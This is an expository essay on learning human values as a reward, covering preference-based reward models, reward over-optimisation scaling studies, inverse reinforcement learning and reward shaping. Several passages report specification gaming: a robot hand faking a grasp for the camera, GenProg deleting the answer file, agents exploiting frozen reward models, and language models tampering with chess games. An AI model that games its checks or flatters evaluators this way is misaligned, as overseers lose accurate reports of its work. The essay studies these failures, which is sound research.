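One could also define the right answer as the one people would give under better conditions. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, notes that a system needs some definition of "human values" before it can learn them. The long-standing proposal is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The essay finds this definition rather hand-wavy. The definition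 has the right form, since it sets a standard outside the learned model by which the model could be wrong, but nobody can carry out the extrapolation.

*Magical Categories* explains why a larger training set does not remove the problem. Yudkowsky imagines a network that has learned to tell smiles from frowns, cats and boats, and later meets a microscopic smiley face assembled from molecules. The training examples fit both a rule that counts it as a smile and a rule that doesn't. He says the correct answer depends on the preferences of the people who wanted the classifier, and the examples do not include that information. He also discusses Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was long disputed in public. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught anyone whether to switch it off, because nobody in ancient Greece faced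 such a choice when deciding who was alive.

Critics have a fair answer to the smiley-face example. Many rules fit any set of examples, but networks are more likely to learn some than others, and present-day language models correctly output that people who want more smiles do not want molecular ones. This answer works because almost everyone agrees about molecular smileys. In the Schiavo case, informed people disagreed, and a network that generalised exactly as people do would have reproduced their disagreement. Wei Dai raises a similar point in a comment on Pope (2022), *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, asking how anyone can make sure that an AI learns the correct version of doing what is right, which many people care about but professional philosophers dispute. New types of chess position never present this difficulty, because the rules cover them however strange they look.

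### Where the correct answers come from

The rules of chess also provide as many training labels as anyone can pay to compute. One machine could finish a game of 80 half-moves in about a second if it ran at the speed AlphaZero reached in its match and used 800 simulations per move, as McGrath and colleagues did in training. In about 30 hours, it could play 100,000 games and label some eight million positions with the results.

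A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a LessWrong post about what language models might borrow from AlphaGo, calls Go a convenient special case in which computation and data are the same thing. The tree of possible Go games is a mathematical object, so a computer can explore it without a physical board or human input. Even a program that has learned a slightly faulty model of the rules can correct it by playing some real games.

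The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports a thought experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in which AlphaGo has to learn without this supply, from human feedback as chatbots do. People look at pairs of Go positions and pick the one they prefer. About 100,000 such choices train a reward model, and AlphaGo then learns to score well on the reward model instead of learning to win. At a minute per choice, one person would need about 42 working weeks to provide these labels, while a machine can produce more than that number in an afternoon.

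Errors that the judges share matter more than the difference in speed. If the judges have the same mistaken idea about which positions are good, their next 100,000 choices will contain it too. In a post quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy describes the reward model as a "vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people, which a language model soon learns to exploit. He thought the remedy was an objective reward equivalent to winning the game, but that one was very hard to find for open-ended work such as summarising an article.

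Karpathy wrote that in August 2024. Developers have since trained language models extensively on mathematics and programming problems, and the models have become much better at both. This supports his account, since these subjects are the most like chess in that a computer can check the answer. The training has not produced a checker for summaries, let alone for kindness, and a later report in The Decoder suggests that he does not regard the basic problem as solved.

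The shortage of labels also limits how far Sutton's views support the argument about values. He wants programs that can make their own discoveries, rather than programs that contain what people have already discovered. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, have since argued that the next generation of AI cannot simply copy people. A model of human values trained on human judgments uses a general method, as Sutton recommends, but everything it learns comes from people. Computation cannot replace those judgments unless somebody first specifies what makes a value judgment correct.

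### The weaker lesson

A defender of the argument can best reply by making a weaker claim. Chess, Go and face recognition show that a network, given enough examples, can learn a function too complicated for anyone to write down. People's judgments about what is good probably follow such a function, so a network trained on many of them should predict new judgments better than a list of principles written by a committee would.

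This argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on confusing two senses of "value". It also applies to much of what a helpful system has to know, including which actions will hurt someone and what a vague request probably means. Grace's point about missing noses supports it too. A thousand judgments about particular cases may reflect considerations that people would forget to put in a written list, or that nobody could have named.

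In chess, a match showed that learning was better. No 1,000-game match could settle a dispute between two constitutions for an AI system, so a defender of learned values can fairly say that written lists are just as hard to test. But without such a test, the claim that learned values are better than written ones rests on arguments about the kinds of error each is likely to contain. Those arguments may well be right, but they are less conclusive than a match score.

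The weaker lesson also leaves people with much to specify. They must choose whose judgments to collect, what to ask, and what to do when the answers conflict. If they set the goal as "whatever serves human values", they would still have to say what that phrase refers to. DeepMind (2020), in a blog post on AI and human values, distinguishes writing a reward function from learning one, and observes that technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose.

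Humans are arguably a better precedent than games. Quintin Pope, in the essay Wei Dai commented on, argues that we should look at how people acquire their values to learn what values an AI will acquire. People learn their values within one lifetime, from experiences they find rewarding. Someone who grew up fond of dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and gaining more power would not make them want one.

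Pope thinks human values depend on the human brain's reward system as well as on experience. When a reader asked about a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society, he replied that it would probably come to value very different things because it would lack that system. People start with this reward system somewhat as AlphaZero starts with a score for winning. The parallel is limited, however, because the values people learn are plainly more than forecasts of reward. Pope points out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved, which shows that they keep to their values even when these conflict with reward.

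So people are at least one case in which learning produced ends, and chess programs offer no such case. This is only partly encouraging, because people's ends diverged from the signal that trained them, as Pope readily acknowledges. A developer who trains an AI on approval might also get ends that differ from those the approval was meant to encourage.

### Modelling values and adopting them

An AI system might learn an accurate model of human values and use it to predict or manipulate people without acting on those values itself, just as a confidence trickster often knows very well what his victim cares about. Game-playing networks can also represent something without pursuing it, though harmlessly. McGrath and colleagues could recover the balance of material from AlphaZero's internal activity, yet AlphaZero gives up material whenever that improves its chances.

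Writers on AI risk have disagreed for years about what the main difficulty is. *Magical Categories* argues that it is communicating human values, because no set of training examples fully marks out the boundary of "good". Others argue that a sufficiently capable system will know what people want and that the hard part is making it care. Language models learn vague human concepts far better than most people expected in 2008, so communication looks easier than it did, but getting a system to care about what it has understood looks about as hard as before.

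Whether a better understanding of human values helps also depends on when a system acquires it. Some argue that by the time a system can model human values accurately, it will be too capable for anyone to change its goals. But current models already give sensible answers to many moral questions, and their developers can still retrain them. People disagree about whether those answers are sensible enough, because the views people would hold after careful reflection might differ a good deal from the answers they would give today.

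A programmer could make a system like AlphaZero adopt learned values by replacing the game result with the learned model of values. The search would then favor whatever that model scored highly, including anything it scored highly by mistake. A language model has no separate place to put such a model. Whatever it has learned about right and wrong is spread through the same network that produces its next word, and further training determines how much that knowledge influences what it does. The models that tampered with their chess games could probably have explained why tampering isn't winning, but they tampered anyway.

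Someone also has to choose which model to adopt. Predicting approval does not require a network to distinguish honest persuasion from flattery when both work. A system trained to seek that predicted approval will flatter people whenever flattery is easier. Somebody has to decide that approval won by flattery does not count, which is the sort of instruction that learning values was supposed to make unnecessary.

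None of this is a reason to write values down instead of learning them, because a system could also read a hand-written list, predict exactly how the people who wrote it would apply it to any case, and still do something else.

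## Experiments in which the objective itself was learned

Researchers have come closer to comparing a learned objective with a written one in other fields than in chess, where the history of programs includes no such comparison. They worked first with video games and simulated robots and later with language models. In these experiments, people compare pieces of behaviour, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict which they will prefer. A second system, the agent, then trains with the reward model's output as its reward.

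The reward model is an estimate by both of the earlier tests. If people wanted something else, they would choose differently and retraining would change the model, and their next choice can show that the model was wrong. But the agent gets no other reward, so whatever the model scores highly counts as success for the agent, even when the score is mistaken.

### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method that later work builds on. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or skips the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

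The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and these add up to a total, R. It predicts the choice between clips A and B from the difference between their totals:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

This is the logistic function. Equal totals give a prediction of 50%, and the prediction approaches certainty as the gap widens. If three moments of clip A score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0, and clip B totals 1.0, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. In the second case, the computer adjusts the network to bring the two totals closer together. If people choose clips like A over clips like B nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is log 9, about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings work the same way, since the gap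 between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. The 73% then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Without this allowance, one slip on an obvious pair could introduce a large error into the model.

Comparisons show only how the clips' totals differ, so the learned reward has no natural zero. If the model added 5 to every clip's total, its predictions would stay the same. The researchers rescaled the reward to a standard spread before the agent trained on it. During training, people kept comparing the agent's latest clips, and the reward model kept learning from their answers.

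### Tasks with a hidden score

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that already had a written reward and hid it from the agent. In the Atari video games, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. They then measured success by the hidden reward, which is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Because the written reward defines success, the experiments can show that a learned reward is better guidance for the agent but not that it is a better definition of the task. Such guidance is like the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn a task somebody else has defined.

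On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons between clips of behaviour nearly matched agents trained on the written reward. In other runs, a program replaced the person and always chose the clip that earned more of the written reward, which was hidden from the agent. With 1,400 of these artificial labels, the agents did slightly better than with the written reward, perhaps because the reward model gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. On a task with a walking robot called Ant, human labels clearly beat artificial ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

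The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and the results varied widely:

- In Enduro, a racing game, the agent with human labels beat an agent that trained on the game's own score with the same algorithm. The score rewards passing other cars, which an untrained agent almost never manages, while people gave credit for any progress towards passing. A different algorithm did about as well from the score alone.
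- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 artificial labels matched the game's score or came close.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents with artificial labels improved a good deal but never caught up with those that trained on the score.
- In Q*bert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Programs trained on human labels generally did as well as those trained on artificial labels, or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. About 5,000 human labels took five hours, which the researchers priced at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

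Christiano and colleagues chose the aim of each task and explained it in a written guide for the people who compared the clips. For Pong, they wrote that knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past your own is bad. For a robot called Hopper, the first priority was to move right, with height as the tie-breaker. The researchers therefore still wrote down the objective, but in English instead of code, and the network learned a reward from how people applied it to the clips. That reward could include only what people could see, so the researchers dropped the original robot tasks' penalty for using too much force, which doesn't show up in a video.

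### A backflip, judged by the experimenters

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. In Enduro, they trained an agent to stay level with the other cars, which the game's score would not have encouraged.

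OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, compares the learned backflip with a written one. Its authors spent two hours on a reward function that comes to

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × work + 0.05 × slide)

where *spin* is the speed of the backward roll, *work* is a measure of how hard the motors drive the joints, and *slide* is backward movement. The robot that trained on this formula could do a backflip too, but the authors thought it "a lot less elegant".

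This direct comparison between a learned objective and a written one favours the learned one. The evidence is weak, though, because the group that invented the method also supplied the comparisons and judged the result by their own opinion, knowing which robot was which. Their comparisons could also favour an elegant flip, which their formula had no term for. Nobody tested whether a third hour of work on the formula would have closed the gap. The backflip does show that an hour of comparisons can produce a usable objective for something that is awkward to describe in code. DeepMind (2020) makes the same general point in a blog post on objectives that systems satisfy in unintended ways, noting that people can often recognise the result they wanted even when they would struggle to specify it in advance.

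A person can still misjudge what happened. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have grasped it. The reward model may have predicted people's choices perfectly well, since the people themselves were mistaken. The finished robot would have passed a test in which the same people rated it through the same camera. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge, which they could do because they knew what a grasp was without consulting the ratings.

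### Atari with demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated recordings of a human player, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game score, which was hidden from the agents. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and the agents outperformed humans in Pong and Enduro.

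Success again meant the hidden game score. The researchers also compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm and the same recordings, but trained on the game's score:

| Game | Average score with learned reward | Average score with the game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
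| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better in two of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is unequal, since the reward model received feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. But human labelling mistakes had no effect on the learned reward, because no person labelled the pairs of clips used to get these scores. Most of the labels came from the game's score, and the rest came from a rule that ranked a clip of the recorded human player above one of the agent.

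Some of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves. If one clip earns 10 points, a clip that earns 11 and a clip that earns 100 both get the same label for beating it. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air, the labels didn't show how much more bringing divers up is worth than shooting. The researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agent and put a small penalty in its place. The agent gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost by drowning, so it never learned to surface.

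Beamrider was the only game in which agents did better with human comparisons than with artificial labels. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores dangerous rooms and collects keys, doesn't take away points for dying, but the human judges marked deaths down, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart.

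A learned reward that penalizes dying can be right even though the hidden score has no such penalty, since someone teaching a machine to play might reasonably want it to stay alive. The passive agent still failed, because the same people also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. They had marked down deaths because dying usually hinders progress, and the agent learned to avoid dying without making progress. People also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

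### Reward models that nobody corrects

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, the Hero model rewarded shots that just missed a spider, the Montezuma's Revenge model rewarded a move that looked like grabbing a key, and the Private Eye model rewarded moves that seemed to lead to catching a suspect.

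Agents in the normal runs sometimes found such tricks, but the tricks appeared in the clips and were labeled as bad, and the reward model changed. The exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

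The reward model's output suggested that the agents were doing better than ever, but the game's hidden score showed that they were not. In a task without a score, a person would have to watch the agents to notice that they were exploiting the reward model. During AlphaZero's training, game results provided this check automatically.

### How true quality falls as the measured reward rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score so far that true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgments to trace this carefully would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on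 those labels. They then selected answers, or trained a language model, for a high proxy score and checked the results against the gold model.

The simplest way to select is *best-of-n*. A language model writes *n* answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how hard the proxy is being pushed, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which tells how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original language model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With *d* as the square root of KL, the gold score followed these curves:

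R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For example, suppose that for best-of-n α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values. Quality peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 answers. At the best of 60,000, quality has dropped to 0.66, although the proxy score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

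Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

Any imperfect measure causes some shortfall. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected quality only 1 point above the mean, because noise accounts for half of its lead on average. But a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality here, so harder selection would still help. Since the measured curves turn down, the proxies' errors must be worse than this, perhaps because they are largest for unusual answers.

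Gao and colleagues used the gold model as a cheap, consistent standard, so their curves show how well a small network copies a large network's judgments. Human judgments affect the curves only through the large network's training. Both networks belonged to the GPT-3 family, and any mistake they shared would not appear in the curves. The shape of the curves is therefore good evidence that over-optimisation happens, but the height and position of the peak may differ when people are the judges.

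Some later methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second of the two formulas also fits these methods when GPT-4's choices are the standard. Over-optimised models often write longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

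### What more comparisons buy

If over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model, training the model on more comparisons should postpone it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much this helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

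This growth is very slow. As *M* goes from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, but that estimate depends on the exact formula, which is uncertain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and by that formula 150 million comparisons would be enough. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Returns diminish sharply under either formula, and growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly throughout.

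Aouad and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which choosing a good answer is like picking the largest of many random numbers. The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 is 2.5 above, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. They prove that in this model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

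σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *K* is the KL that the system may use, and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* is larger than the second term, harder optimisation cannot raise the limit and only more comparisons can.

The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer does not help predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between answers, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. They have not tested it with human preferences, and people who disagree or share a prejudice might produce errors that no number of comparisons would average out.

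### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need the reward model. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or runs tests on new software, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a written objective, like the rules of chess. Because no network scores the answer, longer training cannot lead the model to exploit a network's scoring errors.

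DeepSeek used both fixed and learned rewards to train R1, one of the models that tried to tamper with their chess games. For mathematics and programming, it used fixed checks because it had found learned reward models too easy to exploit in long training runs. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check in this way.

Fixed checks have gaps too. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes GenProg, a program that repairs software by trying out changes. In one case, GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the test was whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another case, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched.

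The same list includes an example in which the reward was learned. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a network trained to recognise pictures of the finished task. The robot found a peculiar way to move its arm that made the network output a success probability of 1.0, even though the task was not done.

A programmer who sees the empty list can add a line requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, and that trick will never pass again. To repair a reward model, people can label pictures of the peculiar arm movement as failures. This will probably stop that movement, but nobody can read the network to make sure that a slightly different one won't work. Written checks are therefore better where people can state nearly everything that matters, as they can for a sum or a game of chess. Where they can't, as with the elegance of a backflip,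 a written check always omits what they couldn't state, while even a flawed reward model may capture some of it.

An objective is rarely either entirely specified by people or entirely learned. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), people first name the values that matter in a situation. The system then learns from comparisons and demonstrations how well each course of action serves each value, and how much weight each person gives to each value. It adds up the weighted scores to predict what that person would choose. In the toll road example, people would name time and money, and the system would learn how much each driver will pay to save five minutes.

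This resembles Samuel's checkers program, in which he supplied the list of terms and the program found the weights. If people forget to list a value, the system cannot give it a weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the second, the values were correlated, which made the weights hard to learn. If the fastest road is usually also the cheapest, seeing a driver take it every day reveals little about whether speed or cost matters more to them.

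## Why ends are hard to recover from choices and evaluations

A man who does not know the rules of chess watches a master play. She moves her queen away whenever an enemy piece attacks it, and she gives up lesser pieces to save it. He might reasonably conclude that the aim of the game is to keep the queen. In another game, she gives up the queen, and two moves later the game stops with the enemy king trapped. He can drop his first guess, but she may want to trap the king, to finish quickly, or to keep her queen unless giving it up gains her something better.

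A man who has only a master's moves to learn from isn't told the reasons for them. A network that learns to evaluate positions has an easier task, because the rules label every finished game with its result. A system that tries to infer what people want from what they choose has the same difficulty as the man, because it has their choices but not their reasons.

### Many aims fit the same moves

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward. The set always includes at least one useless reward function, the one that is zero everywhere. Under that function no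 policy beats any other, so every player's policy is optimal, not just the master's.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the candidate rewards, and they preferred those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the person has.

Watching a player for longer helps only up to a point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a player who gets 2 for a win and −2 for a loss should make the same moves as one who gets 1 and −1. It matters much more whether she wants the queen or the win, because a helper who got that wrong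 would give her bad advice whenever going after the queen made her less likely to win.

The man could learn more by changing the rules. If the queen could move only one square at a time, a master who wanted to win would exchange it for a rook, while one who loved queens would go on guarding it. This applies the retraining question to a person instead of a program. In theory, an observer who could see optimal behaviour under every possible set of rules could clear up this kind of ambiguity. But the master would have to play perfectly under all of them, which people don't do.

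### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose the master overlooks a knight move that attacks her king and queen together, and loses the queen. Any spectator would call this a blunder. An observer who doesn't yet know what she wants could also conclude that she meant to lose the queen.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person by two unknowns, her reward function *R* and her *planner p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. Her policy is p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that he already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. He still has to divide this behaviour into what she wants and how well she pursues it, and he can do so in many ways, because for any reward function there is a planner that turns it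 into her behaviour.

Each row of this table leads to exactly the same games:

| How she chooses her moves | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Looks for moves that serve her aim, with some typical human errors | To win |
| Does the reverse of what the first player would do for the same aim | To lose |
| Takes whatever pays most on the next move | To make precisely the moves she makes |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | Nothing |

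The explanation in the first row looks sensible, and the others seem contrived. Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong made the rule precise by measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

By that measure, the contrived explanations are among the simplest. A planner and a reward together determine the master's moves, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves alone. The last two rows add only a line or two to that shortest program. The second row adds only two minus signs to the first, one on the reward and one inside the planner, so the two are about equally simple, and Occam's razor can't distinguish a master who wants to win from one who wants to lose and is always wrong about how to do it.

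These results assume a programming language in which such small changes take little code. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first.

Mindermann and Armstrong also believe that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the contrived ones. They offer arguments for this conjecture but no proof. An account of a person's errors has to include how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as an error. All this is plausible, but the tie between the first two rows doesn't depend on it.

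Inferring the wrong reward function from a person's behaviour could lead to large losses. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, who studied systems that receive a corrupted version of their reward. If an assistant has no information about how a person errs, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

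People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which the two call *normative assumptions*. The spectators assume that a chess player wants to win, which they could have learned from the rule book but not from her moves alone.

Practical methods contain such assumptions too. The reward models of the previous section rely on a formula in which people usually pick the clip with the higher total reward. Accepting that formula already rules out the player who wants to lose. The result therefore shows that part of the answer comes from the researchers, who decide what a choice is evidence of, and that observing more choices won't correct that decision if it is wrong. It doesn't show that reward learning must fail.

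### Guiding a learner and paying it

A mistake about the reward may not matter if it leaves the best policy unchanged. The precaution described earlier for chess, which was to reward only changes in a measure of progress Φ, comes from a general theorem on this point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered a learner that receives an extra reward

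F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it goes from state *s* to state *s′*. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state, however foolish. Every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no others become so.

The extra rewards cancel as they did in the chess example, even with a discount. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second takes away Φ(s₁), which the discount shrinks to the same γΦ(s₁). Over the whole future only −Φ(s₀) is left:

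F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The learner can't change its current state, so it loses the same amount of reward whichever action it takes, and the ranking of its actions stays the same. (In a task that ends and has no discount, Φ must be zero at the end.) Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

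Rewarding the learner with Φ itself is one of those other changes. Suppose a chess program can give checkmate at once, for a reward of 1. If it doesn't, the game will go on for 60 more moves in positions that Φ correctly rates at 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. A program that receives Φ on every move collects 60 × 0.5 = 30 by playing on, plus an expected 0.5 from the result, so it declines the checkmate. Now suppose the program instead receives only the change in Φ on each move, and Φ rates the present position at 0.9. Checkmate brings 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and playing on brings 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the program gives checkmate. The gap between the two choices is 0.5, the same as without Φ.

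Researchers ran into this problem before the theorem existed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem give a simplified example in which every step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 in total and a step back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can keep gaining reward without reaching the goal. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, going forward and back earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

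The ideal choice of Φ is the optimal value function, V*, which is a perfect evaluation function. Each state's future value then becomes zero, so the learner can tell which action is best from the next reward alone. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, a learner that receives these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ as its first guess at the values. Experience can correct a first guess but not a reward, so an evaluation can safely guide a learner but can't safely serve as its reward.

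The theorem adds a difficulty for the man watching the master. One master might care only about the result, while another also takes pleasure in every gain of material and feels equal pain at every loss, including the loss of any lead she still has when the game ends. Both have the same best moves in every position, so he can't tell them apart by watching them play. Choosing the second description does no harm, because the pleasures and pains cancel, but he could go wrong if he notices the pleasures and misses the pains.

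### Conflation in a three-state example

Alice's assistant, described at the start, would make a mistake of this kind if it took her choice of vegetables, made for her health, as a taste for them. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation* and define it exactly. Let *r* be the reward function that expresses a person's terminal goals and V* the optimal value function. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

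c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some *β* above 0 and up to 1. The numbers *c* (which must be positive) and *k* only adjust the units and the zero point. The *degree of conflation*, β, is the share of the proxy that comes from value. At β = 1, the proxy is simply the value function.

One might hope that a small β would do only a little harm, or even help, since the proxy would reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small environment to show that this hope can fail badly. It has three states, and the agent can try to move or stay in each:

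- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent usually spends a long time here.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. From here the agent can move on to the last state at once or stay as long as it likes.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. The agent always goes from here back to the common state.

The task never ends, and the agent's score is its average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average.

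Now suppose that the proxy is right about two of the states but gives the middle one a reward of 1 instead of −1:

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays in the middle state forever, and its average true reward of −1 is the worst any policy can get. The proxy gives the terminal goal 20 times the reward of the middle state, but that isn't enough, because the agent can get the middle state's reward on every step and the terminal goal's only once every 102 steps.

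The proxy here has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10. The middle state is one step from the goal, so its value is nearly as high as the goal's. Measured from the common state, the middle state's value is about 18.6 and the goal's is about 19.8. A mixture of nine parts reward and one part value gives the middle state a proxy reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, which is close to 1. Once the degree reaches about 0.06, where the middle state's proxy reward is 0.2, the best policy for the proxy already switches from moving on to staying.

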